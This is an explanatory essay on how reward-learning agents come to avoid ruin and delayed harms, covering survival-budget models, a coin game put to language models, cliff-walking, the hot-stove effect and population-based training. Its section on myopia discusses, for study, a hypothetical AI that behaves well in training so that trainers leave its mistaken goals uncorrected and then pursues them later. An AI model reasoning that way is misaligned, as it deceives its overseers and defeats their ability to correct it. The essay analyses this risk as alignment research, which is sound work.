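When many steps remain, it is worth protecting the conversation from ending early. At a budget of 21, no single moderate answer can end it. From a budget of 10, the assistant can reach 21 safely by asking for more detail eleven times. It can also get there in two steps, by giving one extreme answer and asking once, but this carries a 5% chance of ending the conversation. The safe route takes nine steps longer. An assistant with a comfortable budget earns about 7 per step, so the delay loses about 63 in reward. The risky route loses an expected 5% of all future reward, or 0.35 for each remaining step. The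 two losses are equal at about 180 steps. This rough estimate fits the exact policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, which stop using the risky answer somewhere between horizons of 100 and 200 steps.

### Budget and horizon

Their theorems generalise the example. With a large enough budget b, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward at every step, as if there were no danger of ruin. It is enough for b to be larger than the greatest possible loss multiplied by the number of steps left, because the agent then cannot run out and the cap never applies. This bound shrinks as the end approaches, and it can be higher than necessary. For the assistant with one step left, the bound is 100, but the moderate answer is already the best choice when b is above 50.

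With a small budget and a long horizon, the agent takes the action that is most likely to survive the next step. Let β be the smallest margin by which the safest action beats any other in survival probability, and ε the most capped reward that the agent gives up by choosing it. Let v_max and v_min be the highest and lowest values of the future over all positive budgets. The agent plays safe if

β ≥ (ε + v_max − v_min) / v_max.

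(The paper's printed definition of ε subtracts the rewards in the opposite order, but its proof needs the order given here.) In a long task, v_max grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps left. If a poor agent can escape danger in a few steps and then earn as much as a rich one, v_max − v_min grows much more slowly. The right-hand side then falls towards zero, and the agent should give up reward for even a tiny gain in safety.

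Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for this last step informally, and it does not always hold. If every action available to a poor agent risks ruin, its expected future reward stays a fixed fraction below the rich agent's however long the task lasts, and the condition may never hold. The assistant avoids this problem because it can always ask for more detail.

A related result concerns survival to the end of the task rather than through the next step. Every run that ends in ruin has the same total, −b, because the agent loses its current budget and everything it adds later. If P is the probability of lasting to the end after a given action, and ν the average return of the runs that do last, the action is worth

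P · ν − (1 − P) · b.

The agent should therefore choose the safer of two actions when b times that action's advantage in P is at least its disadvantage in P · ν. A larger budget strengthens this reason for caution, because the agent loses more if it is ruined.

With a small budget and little time left, the agent gambles. Let R⁺(a) be the expected reward of action a counting only its good outcomes. For the assistant, R⁺ is 9.5 for the extreme answer, 9 for the moderate one and 1 for asking. When the budget is small enough, the agent takes the action with the highest R⁺, here called g, provided that for every other action a

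R⁺(g) − R⁺(a) ≥ v_max · P(a turns out well) − v_min · P(g turns out well) + b.

At the last step there is no future, so g only has to lead by b. This condition is also sufficient but far from necessary. It guarantees the assistant's extreme answer only up to a budget of 0.5, although that answer is best up to 50. The theorems establish that agents behave differently in these regions, but finding the boundaries requires solving the particular problem.

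Jarne Ornia and colleagues also solved a randomly generated problem with ten actions and rewards from −20 to 20, and found the same pattern. They computed all these policies by working backwards from the last step using known probabilities, which involved no learning.

### Why a larger penalty may change nothing

The people who deploy an agent may bear the losses it escapes. With a budget of 10 and one step left, the extreme answer is worth 9 to the assistant but 4.5 to someone who bears the full −100. That person would prefer the moderate answer, which is worth 7 to them.

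A heavier penalty for upsetting the user does not change the assistant's choice, because max(−10, −100) and max(−10, −1,000) are both −10. Once the loss exceeds the budget, no penalty on the bad outcome can change the choice, unlike in the case of the loose wheel, where some finite penalty was always large enough to make a short-sighted robot stop. Potential-based shaping cannot help either, since it preserves the best policy, which is the policy that needs to change.

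Jarne Ornia and colleagues show how a designer who sees outcomes but not actions can instead use a bonus to steer the agent away from an unwanted outcome. Suppose an action a′ can produce that outcome, and another action a leads only to outcomes that a′ never produces. A bonus on all the outcomes of a then doesn't raise the expected reward of a′, and a large enough bonus makes the agent choose a. If every alternative shares outcomes with a′, the bonus also raises the expected reward of a′, and even a large bonus is no longer guaranteed to work.

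Asking for more detail always leaves the user neutral, which the extreme answer never does. A bonus of slightly more than 8 for a neutral user therefore makes the assistant ask instead of giving the extreme answer in the last step. But the assistant then avoids the −100 by never answering the question, and the designer gets 1 instead of 7. Steering the assistant to the moderate answer is harder, because the moderate and extreme answers can both satisfy the user. If the designer changes only the reward for a dissatisfied user, that reward must become positive before the assistant prefers the moderate answer, which means rewarding the assistant when it disappoints people.

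Changing the agent's circumstances may work better than changing its rewards. When the budget is above 50, the assistant gives the moderate answer in its last step without any shaping. A longer horizon also helps. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra steps needed is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's position divided by the safer action's advantage in survival.

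The impossibility result also requires the cap to be real. In a simulator, a designer can record the full −100 on the step that ends the episode. The extreme answer is then worth 4.5 to the agent as well, and heavier penalties work again. The result applies where the reward is the resource itself, or where training discards whatever happens after the agent stops.

### A coin game for language models

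In an appendix, Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models on a small version of the problem. The model starts with $1 and chooses between two coins. The silver coin always pays $1, and the golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game stops if the money runs out. The prompt asks a "rational player" to maximise expected returns and choose a coin for the first round.

With three rounds, gold is the better opening because a loss costs only one dollar. Working backwards from the last round, the expected final wealth is $6.875 after opening with gold and $6.50 after opening with silver. With ten rounds, silver is better, by $11 to $10. The best choice can also change within a game. In a twelve-round game, the player should take silver ten times and then, with $11 and two rounds left, switch to gold.

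Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 reason at length before they answer, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash do not. In the ten-round game, all five chose silver. In the three-round game, when allowed to compute as long as they needed, the three reasoning models chose gold and the other two chose silver. When prompted to answer fast and without thinking, the reasoning models also chose silver.

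Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest that limited reasoning makes the models overcautious. But silver also has the higher expected payoff on a single flip ($1 versus $0 for gold), so a model that only compared single flips would choose it in every version of the game, even if it had no concern for survival. The printed answers give some support to both explanations. In its quick answer, Claude mentions that it cannot afford to lose with only $1. In its ten-round answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro counts the full $10 loss against the golden coin and concludes that silver is best for any number of rounds. That conclusion is wrong for the three-round game, where Gemini reached the right answer only by treating the loss differently.

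This evidence is anecdotal, as Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge. They claim no statistical significance and print only one answer for each model and prompt. The models also read the rules rather than learning them by losing money. In their most detailed answers, the reasoning models arrived at gold by calculating ahead, so the test concerns look-ahead planning and provides little evidence about heuristics learned through reward. Training can shape attitudes to risk more directly. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang (2026) found that risk aversion learned at low stakes can carry over to astronomically high ones, though not consistently.

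### Hazards that no choice can change

In the survival model, the agent's own actions determine how likely it is to be ruined. Tannira and Bettencourt mostly consider hazards that occur whatever the agent does, and these have nearly the opposite effect. At each step, the agent may die or be interrupted, or the reward may be lost before the agent collects it. A constant hazard of this kind amounts to discounting. The rule for postponing losses is reversed for gains, so the agent should wait for a reward only while it grows faster than discounting shrinks it.

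In their worked example, a reward grows by the same amount at every step, and the combined discount rate is 0.05 per step. After t steps, the reward's proportional growth rate is 1/t, which falls to 0.05 at step 20, so the agent should collect then. If the agent can collect at step 15 or step 20, it should choose step 20, because the reward grows by a factor of 1.33 while discounting divides its value by only 1.28. If the choice is between steps 20 and 25, it should choose step 20, because the reward grows by a factor of only 1.25 and discounting again divides its value by 1.28. Doubling the hazard shortens the best waiting time to ten steps. Opportunity costs, such as other work the agent could do in the meantime, also shorten the wait, but by reducing what the agent gains from waiting.

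The case for caution therefore grows stronger as the avoidable share of the total hazard rises. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step and has a 10% chance per step of breaking down for good. Over an indefinite run, its expected total reward is 1/0.10 = 10. If maintenance reduces its reward by c per step but cuts the chance of breakdown to 5%, the expected total is (1 − c)/0.05, which is better as long as c is below 0.5. Now add a 10% chance per step that its owner retires it for unrelated reasons, so that the total hazard is 20% without maintenance and 15% with it. Maintenance is then worthwhile only if c is below 0.25, because it prevents breakdowns as well as before but the robot has less future reward to protect.

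Tannira and Bettencourt show that slower growth of a reward and faster discounting lead to the same behaviour, which makes it hard to infer an agent's attitudes from its choices. An agent that takes a reward early may face a high risk of losing it, or may have little to gain by waiting, and an observer cannot tell which from the timing alone. They note that measured impatience in people and animals is ten to a hundred times greater than mortality alone would predict, and they attribute much of the difference to how rewards grow and vary.

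Tannira and Bettencourt's account of poverty includes a utility function that builds the fear of ruin into the agent's preferences. The agent needs a minimum level ȳ to subsist, and its relative risk aversion is η·y/(y − ȳ), where y is what it has and η is its risk aversion when rich. With η = 2 and ȳ = 10, its relative risk aversion is 2.2 at y = 100 and 22 at y = 11. The agent in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' survival model has no such preference, and close to ruin it may be very careful or may gamble, depending on how much time it has left. Tannira and Bettencourt do mention that people in severe need sometimes turn to lotteries, which is closer to the gambling in the survival model.

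### From the best choice to a learned one

Both papers describe what an agent should do. The survival model assumes known probabilities and perfect rationality, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues list the lack of any learning among its limitations. Tannira and Bettencourt leave open how agents estimate hazards from experience and how their mistakes affect their behavior. The results therefore identify conditions in which prudence is worth learning, but an agent might still fail to learn it.

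Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study an agent that has the same kind of budget but does not know what rewards its options give. One of their examples is a drug trial that must stop if too many patients do badly. Learning normally begins with exploration, but here exploration can end the run, and so can bad luck. If every option gives +1 or −1, the best one gives +1 60% of the time and the budget is 3, then at least 0.4³ = 6.4% of runs end after three rounds whatever the agent does. They prove that no policy can guarantee that its shortfall against the best achievable result grows more slowly than the length of the run. A good policy must favour promising options early to keep the run going, explore once the budget is large enough, and only then settle on an option.

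In Tannira and Bettencourt's example of exploration, an untried option has a 10% chance of giving a reward of 1 per step and otherwise gives nothing, and a single try reveals which. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent should try it even if that means leaving a safe option that gives 0.91 per step, and with γ = 0.9, even if the safe option gives 0.52. But a failed try here loses only one step's reward. If a failed try could end the run, the agent might never collect the rewards it had learned about. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) addresses this danger by adding ruin aversion to the objective, with a weight λ that the designer chooses.

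The impossibility result applies to an agent with one life. Training over many episodes removes that restriction, since an agent that goes broke in one episode starts the next with a fresh budget and can learn from ruin. But it still needs enough episodes to detect how ruin affects its average winnings. In the three-round coin game, the two openings differ by $0.375 on average, while a single game under the best play can end anywhere between $0 and $22. A learner that compared average winnings would have to play about 3,700 games with each opening before the expected difference reached two standard errors. After a few hundred games, it could easily prefer the wrong coin.

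## How learning over many episodes produces avoidance: small simulations

An agent that only compares average winnings learns slowly because it reduces each episode to a single number. Q-learning and similar algorithms use more of the information in each episode, because each update to their estimates can pass information about a late harm back one step toward the choice that led to it. In a small simulation, we can follow each estimate as it changes. Such simulations also show that an agent can learn to avoid a harm for reasons that have little to do with foresight.

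### How a late harm reaches an early choice

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the basic rule. The agent keeps an estimate V(S) of the return it can still expect from each state S. When it moves from S to S′ and receives a reward R, it replaces V(S) with

V(S) + α[R + γV(S′) − V(S)].

The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each revision moves the estimate. At α = 1, the revision replaces the old estimate, as in the earlier example of the loose-wheel warning.

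In a shorter version of the delivery robot's problem, the robot can tighten its loose wheel for a loss of 1, which ends the episode, or drive on through three streets and lose 20 as it leaves the third. Here γ = 1, α = ½, and all estimates start at zero. The table gives the estimates after each trip on a loose wheel.

| Trip | Driving on, at the moment of choice | First street | Second street | Third street |
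|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −15 |
| 3 | 0 | −2.5 | −10 | −17.5 |
| 4 | −1.25 | −6.25 | −13.75 | −18.75 |

On the first trip, only the estimate for the third street changes. On the second trip, the robot moves from the second street to the third, whose estimate is now −10, so the second street's estimate falls too. The drop reaches the choice itself on the fourth trip.

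The robot receives the penalty for tightening immediately, so a single repair lowers its estimate of the value of tightening to −0.5, and further repairs bring it towards −1. For its first three trips on a loose wheel, the robot therefore has evidence against tightening and none against driving on. It would look reckless to an observer at this stage, but after the fourth trip the same algorithm prefers to tighten the wheel.

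A longer delay slows learning because the harm has to pass through more estimates, and each revision passes on only a fraction α of the difference. In this example, after n trips, an estimate that is m revisions away from the harm equals −20 times the probability of getting at least m heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. For the choice in the table, m and n are both 4, and the probability is 1/16. If the wheel comes off after fifty steps, m is 51. The estimate for driving on first changes on trip 51, as it does at α = 1, but with α = ½ it moves by less than a hundred-trillionth. It takes until trip 86 to fall below −1, and with α = 0.1 it takes about 400 trips. Designers often choose small step sizes anyway, because small steps average out random variation in rewards.

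The agent could instead wait for the end of the episode and move every estimate towards the return that followed. In the example, the estimate for driving on would then fall to −10 after one lost wheel. But this method also credits or blames each state for everything that happened afterwards. The chapter illustrates this with a commuter who leaves the highway expecting to be home in 15 minutes, gets stuck behind a truck and takes 23. With α = ½, the method adds four minutes to the estimate for that exit, although the truck was probably bad luck.

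Estimates built step by step can also be reused. If the commuter moves to a new office but joins the same highway, the old estimates for the highway still apply. Similarly, a robot that has already learned the value of driving on a loose wheel needs very few trips to learn that a certain pothole is bad because it loosens wheels. This modest generalisation depends on the robot treating the new loose wheel as the same state as the old one. Other methods use a memory to connect a late harm directly to a much earlier choice.

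### Walking along a cliff

Sutton and Barto's best-known example of learned caution is a grid with a cliff. The start is in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are the cliff. In the University of British Columbia's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021), the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. *Numerical Computing with Python* gives code for the task, with a grid 4 squares high and 12 wide, no discounting, and an agent that acts at random 10% of the time.

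The shortest path goes up one square, along the edge and down to the goal, which takes 13 steps. The path through the top row takes 17. A random action has a one-in-four chance of being a step down, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling on each of the ten steps beside the cliff. The chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. The four extra steps are therefore a small loss compared with the expected loss of over 22 from falling. Allowing for repeated attempts and wasted moves, an episode along the edge returns about −50 on average, while one through the top row returns slightly worse than −20.

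In Sutton and Barto's simulation, Q-learning and SARSA learn different paths even though the algorithms are very similar. Both revise their estimate for an action using the reward plus the estimate for an action in the next square. Q-learning uses the best action in that square, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes, even if it is random.

Take a square on the edge from which the goal is seven steps away. Its best action is worth −7, and Q-learning passes that number back to the square before. Stepping off the cliff from there is worth −113, because the agent loses 100 and then needs 13 steps from the start. Moving up or left is worth −9. SARSA passes back each of these in proportion to how often the agent takes the action, which averages out to

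0.925 × (−7) + 0.025 × (−113) + 0.05 × (−9) = −9.75.

SARSA therefore values the square 2.75 lower than Q-learning does, and similar losses add up along the edge until the detour has the higher value. Q-learning assigns a very low value to stepping down, but it values each square as if the agent will never step down again. It therefore learns the edge path, and the agent keeps falling off during training.

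SARSA's caution is an accurate response to the danger that the agent's own random actions create. If the designer gradually reduces those actions to zero, both algorithms end up on the edge. The arithmetic above implies that the edge path beats the top row once the agent acts at random less than about 1.5% of the time. If the designer stops training and switches exploration off abruptly, SARSA's agent keeps taking four extra steps to avoid falls that can no longer happen. If icy ground made the agent slip, the slips would be part of the environment, and Q-learning would also learn to keep away from the edge.

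This kind of caution persists with more training as long as the agent keeps exploring. In another small grid from UBC, where one square carries a penalty of 100, a SARSA agent that acts greedily 80% of the time still takes the safer route after 40 million iterations.

The learned detour may be longer than the risk from exploration justifies. A path through the row just above the edge row takes 15 steps, and the agent usually has to slip twice in quick succession to fall from it. I roughly calculate the chance of a fall at below 1%, so the expected penalty from falling is smaller than the penalty for the two extra steps to the top row and back. Yet the standard illustration of SARSA's result shows the agent in the top row. The step size, α, may be part of the reason. It is 0.5 in the code from *Numerical Computing with Python*, so a single fall can move SARSA's estimate for entering a square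 halfway towards −113. The agent then avoids that square and rarely collects the experience that would correct the estimate.

### The hot stove

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot one again, but won't jump on a cold one either. Learners repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly, so they discover when they have overestimated an option by trying it again, but an underestimate remains because they stop trying the option. Learning is therefore biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even in a learner that has no dislike of risk.

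Suppose a robot can take its usual street, which is worth 0, or an alley that gives +2 or −1 with equal probability. The alley is better on average, by 0.5. The robot tries the alley once and keeps using it as long as its average reward there isn't below 0. Half of these robots get −1 on the first try and never return. Of those that start with +2, about 24% later get enough −1s to bring their average below 0, so they give up too. In total, 62% of the robots permanently reject the better option. Averaging their own rewards is enough to make them look risk-averse. The discount factor has no effect because each trip lasts one step.

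Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even when a bad start makes the learner sample less rather than stop. In his example, payoffs vary around a true average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, the ten extra samples bring the expected final average down to 1/6. If they average −1, the one extra sample brings it up only to −2/3. Over all possible starts, the expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up below the true value. The bias grows with the variability of the payoffs.

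Denrell also considers learners who start with correct beliefs about which payoffs are likely and update them by Bayes' rule, the correct way to combine prior beliefs with evidence. Their beliefs are right on average, but if payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, most of these learners still end up too pessimistic, while a minority are too optimistic, which balances the average.

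Exploration eventually corrects the error. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation also makes learners more willing to take risks. However, these learners stay longer with options that really are bad.

Unlike prudence, the effect protects an agent best from frequent, visible losses, which may not matter much. Learning from small samples can make an agent too cautious about common small losses and reckless about rare large ones. Suppose another alley saves the robot 1 unit on every trip but loses it 200 units on one trip in a hundred. The robot loses 1 unit per trip on average, so it should avoid this alley. But after twenty trips, 82% of robots have never had the large loss. They have only gained from the alley, so they have good reason to keep using it.

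Experiments on people show both the hot-stove effect and reliance on small samples, and researchers disagree about their relative strength. In earlier work by Barron and Erev, people repeatedly pressed one of two unmarked buttons. One always paid 3 points, and the other paid 4 points 80% of the time and otherwise nothing. The risky button paid more on average, and people chose it 63% of the time, which suggests that they gave too little weight to the rare zero. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, repeated the task with 42 students in Kyoto, who chose the risky button only 48% of the time. He concludes that the hot-stove effect is about as important as reliance on small samples. Three of his students pressed the risky button exactly once in 400 trials, which is consistent with the hot-stove effect if that press paid nothing. But this is weak evidence for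 the relative strength of the two tendencies, because the studies tested different people and the overall share of risky choices can't separate one tendency from the other.

Yael Niv and colleagues connected the effect to evolution in 2002. They simulated bumblebees that learned which flowers to visit, and used simulated evolution to select the learning rules. The evolved bees avoided flowers with variable nectar, even when they had evolved in a world without that variation. Niv and colleagues attribute this to fast learning, which evolution had favoured. A bee that learns quickly gives a lot of weight to its latest visit, so one empty flower can make it switch to another kind. It then doesn't learn that the variable flowers are just as good on average.

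### Selection among learners

Evolution in the bee simulation is an example of an outer loop, a process that compares whole learners and keeps the successful ones. The loop selects for whatever makes learners succeed over a longer period, even if each learner responds only to its own immediate rewards.

An outer search can choose the rewards that agents learn from. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg (2010) searched for the reward functions that made learning agents most successful over a whole lifetime. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent could eat a worm or carry it away as bait for a more valuable fish. Agents that lived long enough to learn to fish did better with a reward that led them to save the worm, while shorter-lived agents did better with one that led them to eat it. The long-lived agents were pursuing a later gain rather than avoiding a later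 harm, but they made the same kind of sacrifice. They made it because of the reward the search had chosen, just as an agent might make repairs because a designer had added a bonus for them.

The outer loop can also work against the designer's intention. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a test in which an agent should care only about its current reward. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it cannot observe. Its rewards are as follows.

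| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | +½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by ½ now and raises it by 1 at the next step. This increases total discounted reward for any discount factor γ above ½, but Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the agent should always defect and fails the test if it cooperates.

The first agents, trained with REINFORCE, almost always learned to defect. REINFORCE is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly and makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that comes with it. The agent chooses without seeing what it did before, so the reward of 1 for having cooperated earlier goes equally often to both current actions. Defecting therefore keeps its advantage of ½, and the agent can't learn the benefit of cooperating however long it trains.

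Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and the algorithm replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% at regular intervals. They judged performance by the reward on the last step of each interval. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the inner algorithm still had γ = 0. An agent that starts defecting among cooperators gains ½ once and then gets −½ at every step, while the cooperators get 0 and survive the next selection.

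Cooperation emerged even when the outer loop selected agents after every step, and so could not reward them for results over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop also picks up a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and is benefiting from it. To separate the two explanations, they replaced the outer loop with one that maximised the summed reward over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when intervals were longer than one step.

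Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop, and 10 of 30 agents cooperated most of the time. When such an agent defects at random after cooperating, it receives +½, and its estimate for defecting rises. If it then switches to defecting, it starts receiving −½, the estimate falls, and it goes back to cooperating. Q-learning attributes the effect of the previous action to the current one, which here happens to favour the better long-term choice. To get this result, however, they had to set the first state to "cooperated" and insert an artificial memory in which defecting had gone badly. Without such a start, every Q-learning agent learned to defect.

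The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's cooperation benefits another. Cooperation fell nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, although it could still reach 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. With swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

A third simulation modelled a news recommender that tries to predict which articles users will click. Its recommendations change users' interests and determine who keeps using the service. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but also caused faster and larger changes in the users. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so the result shows only that an outer loop can increase them.

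### Does short-sighted training produce short-sighted agents?

These simulations bear on a concern in AI alignment. A system with goals its developers did not intend might behave well in training to avoid correction, then pursue those goals later. Like the robot that tightens its wheel, it would be giving up something now to prevent a larger loss. Some researchers have therefore hoped that training agents only on short-term reward would produce agents that never make such trades.

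*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on this proposal, uses the example of a button that gives +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. The researchers want an agent that reliably presses it. The essay distinguishes myopic training, in which only immediate reward counts, from myopic cognition, in which the agent cares only about the present. Myopic training may produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it.

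Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes two kinds of episode. The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit the designers have chosen, such as a chess game or a conversation. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training penalises the agent for neglecting consequences. In a six-month training run, it can be far longer than a conversation, but no longer than six months. In Carlsmith's example, an agent can take +1 for itself each day or give +10 to the next day's agent. A policy-gradient method that counts only each day's reward learns to take the +1, even though agents that give receive more in total, because it credits the +10 to the actions of the day on which it arrives. Krueger and colleagues' first result supports this reasoning.

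The two units can differ in language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Carlsmith notes that the usual architecture lets computations at one position help with predictions at later positions, and that training encourages this. Training can therefore reward a model for preparing ahead, which anyone who treated each token as an episode would miss.

Outer loops have the best experimental support of any route to far-sighted behaviour, but only in toy problems. Developers of large systems also select among training runs, for example when they tune settings and keep the best model. But Carlsmith points out that this selection may be much weaker than the pressure from gradient descent, which adjusts the model step by step. Population-based training copies the agents' learned parameters many times during a run, and Krueger and colleagues needed large populations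 for a strong effect. A company that compares a handful of finished models has far less opportunity to select for cooperation across episodes.

Long-term goals could also arise as a by-product of training. Carlsmith imagines an agent trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes. The goals "as many coins as possible in ten minutes" and "as many coins as possible over all time" might earn the same reward in training, and the agent might learn the second because it is simpler. He compares this with evolution, which never selected anyone for consequences a trillion years away but produced some people who care about them. However, training would only allow the longer-term goal, not require it. Whether the agent learns it depends on which goals are simple for gradient descent to produce, and we can't determine that from the comparison with evolution.

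Immediate rewards can also be based on judgements about the long term. If managers reward a system today for decisions they expect to raise profits over many years, the system may earn the most by aiming at long-term profit. It may equally learn to make decisions that merely look good to the managers. In either case, the system has to consider the distant future in some form.

Other routes to avoidance depend on how a capable agent reasons. An agent in front of the button might think that its predecessor reasons the same way it does. If both refrain, each gets 0, and if both press, each gets 1 − 10 = −9. An agent that cares only about its present reward could then refrain, treating its own choice as evidence about a choice already made. An agent might also refrain because it doesn't know which step it is at. Suppose pressing the button gives +1 now but lowers the reward of every agent after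 step 1,000 by 10. The agent should refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000.

Training may remove the first kind of reasoning. The penalty from the previous episode arrives whatever the agent does now, so a policy-gradient method reinforces pressing. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues from this that if reward-seeking agents meet such situations in training, current methods teach them to defect. The commenter worries more about uncertainty, because the agent's reasoning in that case may agree with what training rewards, so training would do little to discourage it. We can't infer from either argument how an agent will behave in situations that never came up in training.

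A more speculative route starts from an agent that has learned a slightly wrong goal. If it cares only about the current episode, it pursues that goal openly and loses reward. If it also cares about later episodes, it may do what its trainers want for now so that they don't change its goal, and so earn more reward. Gradient descent might then strengthen this concern for later episodes, even though it optimises only short-term reward. But it could instead correct the goal, and it is unclear which change would be easier to make. The agent would also need to understand its training well enough for this concern to increase its reward.

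In Krueger and colleagues' simulations, each agent trained with REINFORCE consisted of a single number that set its probability of defecting. The agent could not represent the next step or plan for it, yet under population-based training such agents gave up reward now for more later. Selection for long-term results can therefore produce far-sighted behaviour without planning.

We can also make the opposite mistake and see foresight in a short-sighted agent. According to *Open Problems with Myopia*, any sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal. An agent that never presses the button may be protecting its next episode, or it may have the goal of not pressing buttons.

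## Experiments on deep reinforcement learning agents facing hazards

The agents in small simulations keep a separate number for each state or action. An agent that faces a new map in every episode cannot do this, because it rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of numbers with a neural network, which can estimate values or choose actions in new situations. The network can apply what it learned about one hazard to another, but it may generalize incorrectly, and its estimates take a long time to settle. The agent's behavior before it reaches the optimal policy therefore matters a great deal.

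### Lava and two measures of distance

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, gave the same learning algorithm several different shaping rewards and compared the results. Their agents had to cross a 9 × 9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. In one task, a line of lava with a single opening divided the grid, and stepping into the lava ended the episode. In the other task, a harmless wall replaced the lava. The map changed in every episode. The agent had no memory and saw only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares around it. It earned a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal within 324 steps, with more for arriving sooner, and 0 otherwise.

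The lava therefore carried no penalty of its own. An agent that stepped into it lost only the reward it could still have earned.

The algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO also trains a critic, which predicts future return, and makes an action more likely when the outcome is better than the critic predicted.

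Khabibullaev and Dandekar used two shaping potentials: the negative straight-line distance to the goal, and the negative length of the shortest path around walls and lava. They scaled both to equal −1 at the start and set them to zero at the goal and in the lava, so that shaping left the optimal policy unchanged. They trained ten agents in each of 16 conditions for 3 million steps per agent, and preregistered their main comparisons. The table gives the results for the lava task. Early deaths are the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava.

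| Extra reward | Early deaths, 7 × 7 view | Final success, 7 × 7 view | Early deaths, 5 × 5 view | Final success, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 76% | 18.7% | 71% |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 93% | 43.0% | 89% |
| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 61% | 58.2% | 71% |
| Straight-line potential, lower near lava | 56.3% | 64% | – | – |
| Bonus for approaching the goal, not potential-based | 7.7% | 0% | – | – |

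Shortest-path shaping sped up learning, as shaping is meant to. Averaged over all of training, agents with the wide view succeeded 84% of the time with it and 56% without it, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0499). Agents with the narrow view succeeded 79% of the time with it and 44% without it, a clearer difference (p = 0.007). Straight-line shaping had no detectable effect on learning speed in this task.

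Both kinds of shaping increased early deaths. With the narrow view, the agents that learned fastest died more than twice as often early in training as those without shaping. A designer who shapes rewards to speed up learning could therefore cause more accidents during training, which matters if the agent learns on a real robot.

The unshaped agents learned to avoid lava. They died in 61% of episodes during the first 50,000 steps, but in only about 2% by the end of training. They still had trouble with the opening. They ran out of time in 22% of episodes, and in most of those they had never crossed the line.

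### Why shaping led agents into the lava

The extra deaths happen because the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. Halfway to the goal the potential is −0.5, and a step into lava raises it to zero, so the agent receives 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5. With straight-line shaping, the best step towards the goal brings only about +0.12, so an agent that considers only the next reward would choose the lava.

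This advantage disappears over a whole episode. The discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, because their sum depends only on the potential at the start. An agent at the halfway point receives the remaining 0.5 gradually if it stays alive and all at once if it dies. Only the task reward differs between the two outcomes, and it is higher for reaching the goal.

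An untrained critic does not predict the lump sum, so PPO treats dying as a success and makes it more likely. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that a critic that had fully learned the shaped task would predict 0.5 more at the halfway point than a critic without shaping. That prediction would account for the lump sum, and the policy would learn exactly what it learns from an unshaped death. The critic has trouble learning this correction because the potential depends on the agent's position on the map, and the agent sees only its surroundings.

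The loose-wheel potential from the earlier example has the same feature. It returned 5 when the wheel came off, but this could not make the accident attractive because the robot lost 20 in the same step. In the present case, no loss offsets the returned reward.

The direction of the guidance probably accounts for much of the reason straight-line shaping caused so many more deaths than shortest-path shaping. If the agent has to walk away from the goal to reach the opening, it loses reward under straight-line shaping but gains reward under shortest-path shaping. Agents with shortest-path shaping also learned to cross sooner, which left fewer early episodes that could end in lava. The lump sum alone can't explain the difference, because halfway along a twelve-move route, stepping into lava beats the best step forward by about 0.38 with the straight-line potential and 0.41 with the shortest-path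 one.

### A bonus that never runs out

Twenty agents, ten in each task, received a simpler bonus for every step that reduced their straight-line distance to the goal. Unlike a potential-based reward, this bonus had no matching penalty for moving away. None of the agents learned its task.

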